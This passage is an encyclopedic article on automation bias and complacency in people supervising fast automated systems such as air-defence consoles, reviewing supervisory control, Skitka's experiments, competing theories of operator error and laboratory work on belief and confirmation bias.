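# Automation bias and automatic reasoning in people who supervise fast automated systems

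## What a supervisor of an automated system does, and what counts as automation bias

Automation bias is relying on a machine's cue instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers first described it in aircraft cockpits. It is now a concern in many other jobs where people supervise a fast and usually correct computer, from reading medical scans to approving military targets. The supervisor may have only seconds to judge whether the computer has made a mistake.

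Suppose an air-defence operator sees a symbol labelled "hostile" on the screen, beside a recommendation to fire, and has about ten seconds to approve or refuse the launch. Before a missile can be launched, a person or a machine has to detect the object, diagnose what it is, decide whether to attack it, and act. In the days of anti-aircraft guns, people did all of this. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army, describes crews who found aircraft by sight and sound and fired at whatever threatened them. Radar then took over much of the detecting. Later, a command-post computer called Missile Minder began to recommend which unit should engage which threat, and Patriot, the missile system that the Army fielded in the early 1980s, had decision logic inside the weapon.

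By the time the symbol appears, the machine has detected the object and done most of the diagnosis. Its software has compared the object's speed, height and course with stored rules, attached the label and drafted a decision. The operator still has to judge whether the label is right, using a display drawn by the same software, and then press a button or leave it alone. Diagnosis needs particular attention because Hawley and colleagues attribute Patriot's attacks on friendly forces in the Gulf wars to misclassified tracks (a track is the system's running record of one object). To catch such a mistake, the operator needs information that did not come from the classifier, such as a radio call or a flight plan. For a supervisor, verification means checking the machine's output against information that does not depend on the machine.

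### Supervisory control

In what engineers call supervisory control, a machine does the task and a person monitors it, approves its actions or intervenes. The idea grew out of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's interest in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so controllers on the ground cannot steer it from moment to moment. Sheridan proposed dividing control between them and the onboard computers. Air defence divides control in much the same way because its targets move so fast.

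Sheridan listed five tasks a supervisor still has: planning, teaching the computer (setting its modes and parameters), monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the result. An operator with ten seconds left is monitoring and perhaps intervening. The planning and teaching happened earlier, when somebody chose the operating mode and classification rules and had time to think.

How much the machine does can vary widely. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles, set out a ten-level scale of automation that engineers still use. The table condenses a later version of the scale and applies each level to the air-defence console.

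| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the console operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Everything |
| 2–4 | Offers all the options, a few of them, or one | Choosing and firing |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it in a limited time | Vetoing or letting it run |
| 7–9 | Acts, then informs the operator always, on request, or at its own discretion | At most, learning what happened |
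| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | Nothing |

Level 5 is management by consent, in which the system acts only after a person approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the system acts unless a person stops it within a set time. If the operator freezes, looks away or cannot decide, a system at level 6 will launch a missile that a system at level 5 would not. Management by exception also leaves less clear evidence afterwards, because a log of button presses looks the same whether the operator agreed with the machine or never looked at the screen.

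The Patriot missile system has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode. John Hawley, a psychologist who first encountered the system in the late 1970s, recalls in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank, that the semi-automatic mode kept the operator very much in the loop and that the automatic mode was a significant jump. In both Gulf wars, crews used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with an operator monitoring.

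A single number for a whole system can be misleading, though. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, rate four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the console example, a person must approve the launch, which is level 5, but the classification ran without human involvement, so the operator is approving a conclusion based on evidence they didn't gather. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) objects instead that the ten-level scale treats any increase in automation as a loss of human control, and vice versa. He treats the two as separate dimensions, so a good design can have a lot of both.

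### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of how automation changes an operator's job. She wrote mainly about industrial process control, with examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, whose job is then essentially to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

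Taking over is difficult because something has usually gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter workload. But skill and knowledge of how the process behaves both fade without use, and someone who once ran the process well by hand may handle it like a beginner after a long period of only watching it. Bainbridge also noticed that people who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must act at once has no time to do this and can decide only on minimal information.

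Watching an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge concluded from the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, and from later ones, that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible for a deeper reason. The computer has the job because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly.

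The argument relies on evidence from other settings, and some of it fits the air-defence console better than the rest. The half-hour limit applies to quiet screens, but an operator in the middle of a raid has too much to watch. "Impossible" also seems too strong when the operator has information that the computer lacks. Nobody can recompute a classifier's output in ten seconds, but an operator who knows that an airliner is due can doubt the label without doing so.

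Bainbridge's point about practice is more convincing. As automation improves, the cases it cannot handle become rarer, so the people who must handle them get less practice. She therefore thought that the most successful systems might need the greatest investment in training. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response instead of a human one. If engineers cannot provide that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

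### What counts as automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in 1996, in a chapter on decision aids, which are systems that alert an operator or recommend an action. They were concerned that people who rely on such aids pay less attention to sources that contradict them. In *Automation Bias*, a study of pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues use the term for errors that come from treating automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", where a heuristic is a mental short cut. Experts seem to be susceptible too, since according to *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, aids often cut short the decision-making of even very experienced people.

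That definition includes a cause as well as an error. An observer can see the error but has to infer that a short cut caused it. The errors come in two types, and an experiment that Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation* has clear examples of both. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right.

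An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. In the experiment, a gauge moved into its red zone, the aid gave no alert and the student did nothing. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation although other available information contradicts it. The student made this error by pressing a button when the aid recommended it, although the gauges showed no reason to. An air-defence operator makes an omission error by overlooking an incoming missile because no warning appeared, and a commission error by approving fire on a track labelled "hostile" while the flight plan on the desk shows an airliner.

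The aid failed to announce six of the hundred events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students who had it followed an average of 3.92 of them. They did so even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

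The students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They responded correctly to about eleven more events among the 88 on which the aid worked, and about six fewer among the twelve on which it failed.

Reliance on a good aid is therefore not a bias in itself. Someone who follows a recommendation because the machine is usually right and nothing better is available is acting sensibly, even when the recommendation turns out to be wrong. Calling the mistake a commission error requires showing that contradicting information was available, and it can be unclear what counts as available when the person has ten seconds to decide. The higher total may be less reassuring than it looks, because it counts every event equally, even though firing on an airliner is much worse than missing a gauge.

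Automation complacency, a related fault, is monitoring an automated system less than its reliability warrants. It concerns how a person spreads attention over a whole shift, while automation bias concerns how the person responds to a particular cue or its absence. Both can contribute to an omission error, in which an operator misses a problem that the system did not flag. An operator can be complacent for months without making an error if nothing fails. Complacency is hard to prove because a researcher first has to know how often a sensible operator would have checked, and rare glances at a gauge that almost never goes wrong may be about right.

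Policy writers tend to use "automation bias" more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the term to organisations as well as individuals and includes a case study of Tesla. A driver who stops watching the road because the car steers itself would count as complacent in the narrower usage.

People also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call disuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also cites an experiment in which a computer aid made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had the extra work of checking the computer. A student in Skitka's experiment who ignored the aid would have made no commission errors, but would also have lost its help on the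 eleven events where it was useful.

### Reasoning and time

Psychologists distinguish automatic reasoning, which is fast and needs little effort or attention, from deliberate reasoning, which is slow and effortful and weighs alternatives. Many call them System 1 and System 2. Hawley and colleagues explain that the engineer Jens Rasmussen made a similar distinction for control rooms. In his account, people perform practised acts without conscious control, apply stored rules in familiar situations, and work the problem out only when no rule fits. An expert may do automatically what a novice does by consciously following a rule, so automatic reasoning is a large part of being good at a job. In weapons control, the fear is that operators reasoning automatically will accept a machine's cue, find confirmation for it, invent a story that fits it and overlook missing information.

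An operator who approves a wrong label in ten seconds may have let the cue replace reasoning that there was time to do. Or ten seconds may have been too short for reasoning, with or without the cue, and agreeing with the machine was the best policy available. These two problems need different remedies. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement, on the ground that an operator without a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. The window should help if operators lack time, but they may still fail to check the label if the cue itself stops them from looking. The proposal also exempts time-critical defensive systems, which would probably include the battery in the example.

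In Skitka's experiment with students, a gauge that entered its red zone stayed there for ten seconds if nobody responded, whether or not the student had an automated aid. Students without the aid missed almost none of the six critical events, while students with it missed many, so haste alone cannot explain the difference. But reading a gauge takes a glance and hardly any reasoning. The aid replaced looking at the gauges, and it is harder to establish whether a cue also keeps people from weighing evidence they have already seen.

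## Theories of why machine cues displace deliberate reasoning

The students in Skitka's experiment often let the aid read the gauges for them, even though they knew the gauges were always right. Researchers have explained this in three ways. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blames automatic reasoning, which tends to accept whatever a machine suggests. The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that people withdraw attention from tasks a machine seems to be handling. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki pointed out that checking a reliable aid less often may be the right thing to do. Operators might need more time to think if Sharkey is right, fewer competing tasks if Parasuraman and Manzey are right, or a better aid if they already check as often as is worthwhile.

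### Automatic reasoning

Sharkey (2016), in *Staying in the loop*, proposed that the psychology of human decisions should determine what kind of control people have over weapons. He described that psychology in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, a short paper for the states that discuss autonomous weapons under a United Nations convention. Automatic reasoning comes first, he writes, and people can override it when a situation is new or a task demands their attention. But deliberate reasoning uses attention and memory, so stress or pressure to decide quickly easily disrupts it. An operator with only a few seconds to decide may have to rely on automatic reasoning alone.

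Sharkey lists four properties that make automatic reasoning dangerous. He took them, wording included, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). The Marginalian (2013) quotes Kahneman as saying that System 1, his term for automatic reasoning, "infers and invents causes and intentions" and "neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt".

A person who suppresses doubt settles on one reading of an ambiguous scene without noticing that there are others. Sharkey writes that if something looks as though it might be a legitimate target, automatic reasoning will make a person certain that it is. This seems too strong, since the person could just as easily become certain that a track is an airliner. The reading they settle on probably depends on what comes to mind first, which at an air-defence console is likely to be the machine's label.

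People also invent causes and intentions to connect the fragments they have seen. In Sharkey's example, an observer sees people loading muckrakes onto a truck and turns this into a story about people loading rifles. The observer has inferred a hostile purpose without direct evidence.

The bias to believe and confirm includes both automation bias and confirmation bias. In automation bias, an operator who relies on automatic reasoning alone will probably accept a target that a computer suggests. In confirmation bias, the operator then seeks or interprets evidence so that it favours the suggestion. This is the only one of the four properties that Sharkey ties to the computer itself, but it is not specific to computers. If he is right, a wrong suggestion from a trusted colleague should have much the same effect.

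The last property is ignoring absent evidence, which Kahneman calls "what you see is all there is". Sharkey imagines an operator who takes a man firing a rifle for a hostile fighter. A quick look around might have shown that the man was shooting at a wolf that was hunting his goats. In *‘A machine for jumping to conclusions’*, Kahneman told Winerman (2012) that System 1 is a storyteller that makes the best story it can from the available information, so stories based on good and bad evidence can be equally compelling. A person's confidence then depends on how well the parts of the story fit together. Missing evidence doesn't reduce that confidence and may even increase it, because a story with few parts has fewer that can conflict.

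The operator would accept the label "hostile" and read the aircraft's descent as the start of an attack. The screen shows no flight plan, and the operator wouldn't think to ask for one. Sharkey expects all four faults when a person has only a short time to veto an attack, as in management by exception.

His account predicts that operators will accept more wrong recommendations when they are hurried or distracted than when they have time and attention to deliberate. It also predicts that they will feel sure of their wrong answers and tend to interpret any contradicting evidence they see as fitting the machine's label.

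Sharkey grants that automatic processes are essential to normal functioning, but the four properties of automatic reasoning he lists are all liabilities. Kahneman's examples of automatic activity in *Of 2 Minds*, a Scientific American excerpt from his book, include detecting hostility in a voice and, for a chess master, finding a strong move. An experienced operator's immediate feeling that a track doesn't move like a missile would also be automatic, and would be a reason to doubt the machine. Whether automatic reasoning leads operators to trust the machine therefore depends partly on what they have had a chance to learn. If Bainbridge was right that supervisors of good automation get little practice, they may have few such feelings to make them doubt the machine's label.

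### Attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the research on automation complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had mostly studied separately. They concluded that the two overlap and that both depend on how people allocate attention.

Their model begins with complacency potential, a person's tendency to be less attentive when working with a particular system. This tendency depends on how reliable the system is, how constant its reliability is and how much of the task it does, as well as on traits of the person, including personality and attitudes to technology. Whether the tendency changes what the operator looks at also depends on the operator's state, such as fatigue, and on the situation, above all whether other tasks compete for the operator's attention.

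When these factors combine, attention shifts away from the information the operator needs to check the machine. The operator may look at it less often or look without taking it in. Either way, the operator understands the situation less well, but this has no visible effect as long as the machine is right. When the machine is wrong, the operator makes an omission error or a commission error.

Two feedback loops change how readily operators let machine cues replace deliberate reasoning. In one, the operator attends less closely to the machine and nothing bad happens, which encourages the operator to attend even less closely. Psychologists call this learned carelessness. In the other, the operator notices a failure, trusts the machine less and starts checking it again.

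The loop that reduces attention has far more opportunities to run than the corrective loop. If an aid is right 97% of the time, an operator who accepts 20 recommendations in a row without checking has a 54% chance that all 20 are right (0.97²⁰). If the aid is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that 500 in a row are all right is 61%. An unnoticed error also seems like a success to the operator, so the corrective loop runs only if the operator checks, which they have stopped doing, or if the damage is too obvious to miss.

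This model explains some things that Sharkey's four properties leave out, such as why checking should decline over weeks of good service, and why it should decline faster when the operator has other work to do. It also accounts more naturally for omission errors. When a machine stays silent, the operator has no suggestion to believe, but the silence can still leave their attention elsewhere.

Ordinary learning from repeated experience may be enough to explain several patterns in automation complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of an operator, based on networks that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units. The simulation reproduced the basic complacency effect, the effects of task complexity and variable reliability, and the effects of returning control to the operator from time to time.

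Some critics doubt that complacency explains anything. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that the concept replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation could prove it false, and that people apply it to situations it was never meant to cover. It can also lead to circular reasoning after an accident, when an investigator writes that the operator missed a warning because of complacency, but the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning. Dekker and Hollnagel wanted researchers to focus less on uncertain states of mind and more on the characteristics of people's performance.

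Parasuraman and Manzey's model partly avoids circularity. An experimenter can record where people look and which data they open before anything fails, and so measure the shift of attention separately from the error it is meant to explain. Complacency potential is at greater risk of circularity. Researchers have measured it with questionnaires, but if they infer it from low checking, they cannot then use it to explain low checking. The model also includes so many influences on attention that it could explain most results after the fact. Its clearest predictions are that competing tasks affect attention and that people resume checking after they notice a failure.

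### Rational monitoring

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to researchers inferring complacency from missed failures alone. A person with several displays can't look at all of them at once, so even an ideal operator will miss some failures while looking elsewhere. To judge whether someone is complacent, researchers also need to know how often an ideal operator would have looked at each display. In Moray's terms, someone who looks less often than the ideal is complacent, and someone who looks more often is sceptical.

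The calculation can greatly change the verdict. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations an hour and 97 are right. Checking a recommendation takes 60 seconds, so an operator who does nothing else can check at most 60 an hour. The operator catches 80% of the wrong recommendations they check and never rejects a right one.

If the operator chooses those 60 recommendations at random, they will contain 1.8 of the three errors on average, and the checks will catch 80% of these, or 1.44. The operator approves the other 1.56, of which 1.2 are in recommendations there was no time to check and 0.36 are missed during a check. In the log, approving more than half of the machine's errors would look like automation bias, even though this operator has no bias and has worked for the full hour.

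The next step is to ask whether a check is worth making in the first place. Let *r* be the aid's reliability, *d* the share of wrong recommendations that a check catches, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one, and *c* the cost of a check in the same units. Without a check, the expected loss is (1 − *r*) × *L*. With a check, the operator pays *c* and suffers the loss only if the recommendation is wrong and the check misses it, which comes to *c* + (1 − *r*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check pays when this second sum is smaller than the first, which simplifies to:

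(1 − *r*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

In the example, (1 − *r*) × *d* is 0.03 × 0.8, or 0.024, so a check is worthwhile when the loss is more than about 42 times the cost of checking (1 divided by 0.024). If the aid's reliability rises to 99%, the loss has to be more than 125 times the cost, and at 99.9%, more than 1,250 times. An operator who checks less as the aid improves may simply be following this rule.

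A sensible operator, though, would check doubtful recommendations first rather than choose at random. Suppose that 20 of the recommendations look odd and contain two of the three errors. An operator who checks all 20, and then 40 of the other 80, will catch 2.0 errors on average in the same hour, instead of the 1.44 caught by checking at random. The rational account therefore predicts that operators will make fewer checks and also aim them at doubtful cases. Someone who checks rarely and ignores signs of trouble isn't following the rule, however reliable the aid is.

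The result also depends on the assumption that checks never reject a correct recommendation. If they wrongly reject 5% of correct ones, 60 random checks will block about 2.9 correct recommendations while catching 1.44 incorrect ones. Whether the checks are still worthwhile depends on how much harm is done by blocking a correct recommendation.

In air defence, the main drawback of checking a track is that a missile may arrive during the check. If checking only took up time, operators should check every track they can, because a mistaken launch can kill an aircrew, which is a far greater loss than 42 minutes of an operator's time. Suppose that failing to stop a real missile is exactly as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, and that the aid is again right 97% of the time. Checking is then the better choice only if the delay has less than about a 2.5% chance of letting a real missile through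 (0.024 divided by 0.97). Under attack the chance could easily be higher, and it would then be better to approve the machine's recommendation. A faster check would lower that chance and could make checking the better choice without any change in the operator.

These results depend heavily on what a modeller counts as a cost. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned costs to how people divided their attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best way to sample the displays did not depend on the automation's reliability, but people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored in a way that had a higher cost. In the rule above, higher reliability makes a check less worthwhile, so the two models could differ on whether the same person is complacent.

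The rule also does not specify whose loss counts. An operator who gets into trouble for slow work, but hardly ever for approving a wrong recommendation, may check very little, which can be sensible for the operator but bad for everyone else. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on accident investigation, reports a proposal to replace the word "complacency" with two questions, whether the person perceived the risk and whether they tolerated it. An operator who thinks the aid is right 99.9% of the time when the true figure is 97% has misperceived the risk, while one who knows the true figure and approves everything anyway has tolerated it. Only the first would change their behavior after seeing the aid's error record.

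Moray and Inagaki also worried that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor design. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) made a broader version of this complaint in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, twenty years after the folk-models paper. They argue that engineers have treated people as unreliable machine parts since the 1950s and have overlooked how often people adapt to make up for gaps in a design. This is a fair warning against judging operators against a tireless machine, but it doesn't show that operators choose their checks well, which would have to be measured.

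### The dispute over two kinds of reasoning

Sharkey writes that over 100 years of substantial research supports the division between automatic and deliberate reasoning. Psychologists have long drawn similar distinctions, but they disagree about whether there are two kinds of reasoning. This disagreement affects some parts of his argument more than others.

Theories with two kinds of reasoning usually describe automatic reasoning as fast, low-effort, unconscious and prone to bias, and deliberate reasoning as slow, effortful, conscious and more often correct. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that such theories are unclear and lack sufficient evidence. According to Evans and Stanovich's *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (2013), Keren and Schul's main argument is that the features of each kind do not always occur together. Other critics think that the two kinds are ends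 of a continuum, or that a single rule-based process can explain both intuitive and deliberate judgements.

Melnikoff and Bargh (2018) go further in *The Insidious Number Two*, arguing that psychologists should abandon the division between automatic and deliberate processes. They argue that nobody has shown that being conscious, efficient, intentional and controllable go together, and that there are good reasons to think these four features are completely unrelated. For example, a practised driver who brakes at a red light does it with almost no effort, as expected of an automatic process, but also does it on purpose and could decide not to, as expected of a deliberate one.

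Evans and Stanovich defend the distinction between two types of thinking but give up much of the list of features attributed to them. They now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes instead of "System 1" and "System 2", terms that Stanovich introduced, because the old names suggest two single systems in the brain when many different processes are automatic. Type 2 processing needs working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information, and it lets them reason about hypothetical situations without confusing these with the real one. Type 1 processing runs by itself and doesn't need working memory. Speed and bias are typical of Type 1 processing but don't define it. Evans's list of the field's fallacies includes the assumptions that fast thinking must be Type 1 and that bias always comes from Type 1 thinking.

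Pennycook and colleagues, including Evans and Stanovich, replied to Melnikoff and Bargh that a dual-process theory needs only one defining difference between its two types of process, and that the other features need not line up with it. Melnikoff and Bargh answered that a defining feature related to nothing else could not produce any predictions. They also quoted passages in which the same psychologists still describe Type 1 processes as fast and undemanding. *The dual-process turn*, a 2016 paper in philosophical psychology, also argues that the narrower definitions do not save the theory.

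The answer about predictions is convincing against a theory with one isolated feature. It is less convincing against Evans and Stanovich's 2013 claim that the other features tend to accompany the defining ones under particular conditions, because experimenters can test that claim. De Neys, who co-wrote the joint reply, has since argued (2021) that there is no good evidence for choosing between one kind of process and two, and that settling the question would not matter to psychologists.

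Most of Sharkey's argument does not depend on dividing reasoning into automatic and deliberate kinds. People might suppress doubt, invent causes, favour what they already believe and ignore missing evidence even if they had only one kind of reasoning and used it less thoroughly when time was short. The claim that hurried operators accept more wrong recommendations requires even fewer assumptions, because checking a recommendation takes time under any theory of reasoning.

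He does need something like the division to claim that the four properties of automatic reasoning occur together whenever an operator is rushed. If the properties are unrelated, an operator could decide in two seconds and still be full of doubt. Finding one property under time pressure would then be no evidence for the other three, and researchers would have to test each separately.

The remedy also depends on whether reasoning divides into two types. Sharkey wants operators to have enough time to deliberate, on the assumption that deliberation will correct their first answer. In the theory that Evans and Stanovich prefer, Type 1 processing supplies a default response and Type 2 processing may or may not intervene. Extra time then doesn't help if nothing prompts the operator to deliberate. Even operators who deliberate may spend the time thinking of reasons why the machine is right. If reasoning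 is a continuum instead, extra time should help gradually, even without a prompt.

Operators also probably don't have to deliberate to resist a wrong label. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys reviewed the evidence for the common assumption that fast intuition cannot produce some responses, and found no solid support for it. An operator might sense at once that something is wrong, and a useful design might make that feeling easier to act on.

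### Telling the accounts apart

All three accounts are consistent with people accepting many machine errors, and with their accepting more under time pressure. Time pressure cuts deliberation short, leaves less attention for each task and makes each check take up a larger share of the available time. Experimenters can better distinguish the accounts by holding the available time constant and varying something else, as in the table.

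| Change | If automatic reasoning is the cause | If attention is the cause | If operators monitor rationally |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong decision becomes much more costly | Little effect unless it prompts deliberation | More checking if other tasks leave attention to spare | More checking once the loss passes the threshold |
| Operators learn from a briefing that the aid is now less reliable | Little effect on a suggestion already on the screen | Slow change, mostly after they notice failures | More checking at once |
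| The other tasks disappear, but a check costs as much as before | Little effect unless operators use the freedom to deliberate | Much more checking | No change |
| Relevant evidence disappears from the screen | Confidence stays high | No clear prediction | Confidence falls |

An experimenter could also put evidence that contradicts the machine where operators will look, confirm with an eye tracker that they looked at it, and ask them about it afterwards. Operators whose attention was elsewhere should be unable to recall the evidence, while those who reasoned as Sharkey describes should recall it but explain it away, perhaps by deciding that an airliner's identification signal was a trick.

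A rational operator might also side with the aid after seeing contrary evidence, so the experimenter would need to vary the strength of that evidence. If an aid is right 97% of the time, the odds that a recommendation is right are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. The operator should think a recommendation is probably wrong only if the contrary evidence is more than about 32 times as likely to appear when the recommendation is wrong as when it is right. If a wrong launch is much worse than a missed one, weaker contrary evidence should be enough for the operator to refuse to fire. An operator who weighs the evidence will start rejecting the recommendation near the calculated threshold, while one who explains the evidence away will keep agreeing with the aid well beyond it.

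## Laboratory evidence on confirmation, inferred causes and missing evidence

Sharkey predicts that a hurried operator will believe the machine's label, interpret other evidence to fit it, supply a motive for the aircraft and never ask for the flight plan. Psychologists had studied each of these habits long before anyone applied the research to weapons, usually one at a time, with students and without a machine. Their results are uneven, with good evidence that even trained military analysts favour evidence for what they already think, but much weaker support for the claim that people automatically believe whatever they understand.

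### Believing a suggestion

Kahneman took the idea of a bias to believe from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who tested a seventeenth-century disagreement. Descartes held that people can understand an idea before deciding whether it is true. Spinoza held that people accept an idea as they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. If Spinoza was right, interrupting people just after they learn that a statement is false should leave them believing it. Interrupting them just after they learn that a statement is true should not affect their belief, because they have already accepted it.

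Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, gave 35 students a made-up vocabulary lesson. The students read 28 statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", each for eight seconds, and after most of them the word "true" or "false" appeared. Sometimes a tone sounded three quarters of a second later, and the student had to press a button as fast as possible. At the end, the students were asked which statements had been true. In a companion experiment, 20 students watched videos of smiling men, learned whether each man was really happy, and sometimes had to judge whether a tone was high or low.

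| What the students had to remember | Correct without interruption | Correct after interruption |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 55% | 58% |
| False statements | 55% | 35% |
| Sincere smiles | 60% | 65% |
| Insincere smiles | 65% | 35% |

Interruption harmed memory only for false statements. When the students misjudged statements they had never seen, they called them false more often than true, so they had not simply forgotten the interrupted statements and guessed "true". Telling participants beforehand that a smile was insincere did not help. In a third experiment, 30 students learned facts about an imaginary animal called a glark. Speed-reading a false sentence about glarks made them more likely to judge it true about ten seconds later.

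These experiments are well known but small. Each student in the vocabulary lesson saw only two false statements with an interruption. In the experiment with smiles, the researchers analysed data from 18 students, each of whom saw just one interrupted insincere smile with a warning and one without. That is very little evidence that warnings make no difference.

Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) went on to study decisions in *You can't not believe everything you read*. Students read two crime reports in which red type marked the false statements, and then recommended prison sentences. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look milder. According to Read the Sequences, an online collection of essays on reasoning, students who also had to search for the digit 5 on the screen recommended an average of 11.15 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 5.83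 when they made it look milder. Without the extra task, the averages were 7.03 and 6.03 years. In another experiment, time pressure had a similar effect on how much students liked a person they read about.

In all these studies, the experimenters told people which statements were false. An air-defence operator who approves a wrong label has not been told that it is wrong. The closest equivalent at a console is a correction that arrives when the operator is distracted, such as a radio message withdrawing an earlier report of a hostile aircraft while an alarm is sounding. Gilbert's results suggest that the operator might later remember the report but forget the correction.

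Whether that happens seems to depend on how informative the correction is. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that a person learns almost nothing from being told that a twyrin is not a doctor. They showed 20 students faces with statements such as "this person walks barefoot to work", which is uninformative when false, or "this person owns a television", which is informative when false because most people own one. Interruption made the students worse at remembering that a statement was false only when its falsity was uninformative. By that reasoning, a distracted person should remember "it's an airliner" better than "it isn't hostile".

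In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues timed how fast 16 students recognised a word related to a statement they had just read, such as "optimist" after a statement that someone expects things to turn out well. The students took 626 milliseconds when they knew the statement was true, 698 when they did not yet know whether it was true, and 721 when they knew it was false. If people automatically treated unverified statements as true, the second time should have been close to the first. But recognising a word quickly is only an indirect sign of belief, and this sample was also small.

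Prior knowledge also helps people resist false statements. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the vocabulary experiment in a preregistered study that varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to take as false from the start. In *You don't have to believe*, Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann noted that most support for Gilbert's theory came from fictitious facts, about which nobody can have prior knowledge. When they used statements that clearly contradicted what people already knew, distraction did not stop people from rejecting them. An experienced operator should therefore find it easier than a student to reject a label that makes no sense, though a good classifier's mistakes will often look plausible.

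In *Aligning Spinoza with Descartes*, Street and Kingstone (2016) suspected that interrupted people are merely unsure and guess "true" because most people tell the truth most of the time. They showed 82 students silent clips of people lying or telling the truth, told them which was which, and interrupted some clips with a tone. Students who later had only "lie" and "truth" to choose from showed Gilbert's bias after interruptions. Students who could also answer "unsure" did not show the bias, although they chose that answer only about 10% of the time. Consoles rarely have an "unsure" button, and under management by exception an undecided operator in effect approves the launch.

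Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (*The Power of the Truth Bias*, 2018) repeated the crime-report experiment in French with 74 students. One speaker read the true statements and another the false ones, and half of the students had to count forms of the verb *avoir* as they listened. The false statements swayed students who only listened (effect size 0.57) about as much as those who also counted (0.48), where 0.5 is conventionally a medium effect. This is the hardest result for Gilbert's theory to explain, and it also makes the practical problem worse. A second experiment with 43 students, closer to the original, gave the same pattern. Its distracted students got only 18% of their side task right, so it is hard to know how much the task distracted them, but the counters in the first experiment found over 70% of the verb forms.

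In a further experiment, the bias was weaker when Pantazi and colleagues presented the statements in a list instead of a story. False information that fits a story may therefore influence people even when they are paying full attention and know it is false. If so, giving operators more time will not be enough to protect them from it.

Philosophers and psychologists still disagree about Spinoza's view that belief is automatic. *Belief*, a philosophical paper, defends this view partly by arguing that people go on to reason from information they accepted while distracted. Narrower findings are more useful for supervising a machine. People are most likely to hold on to a false suggestion when it is plausible, when they know little about the subject and when they have to answer yes or no. The label "hostile" on an unfamiliar track meets all three conditions.

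### Searching, interpreting and remembering

Confirmation bias can affect how people search for information, interpret it and remember it. Psychologists have studied each effect in separate experiments, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

In 1960 the British psychologist Peter Wason published the classic experiment on how people search for evidence. He told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three numbers. After each proposal, he told them whether the set fitted the rule. A student who suspected "numbers that go up by two" would typically try 1, 3, 5 and hear that it fitted. The real rule was any three numbers in ascending order, so every such set fitted and the student became more confident in the wrong rule. Only six students gave the right rule at their first attempt.

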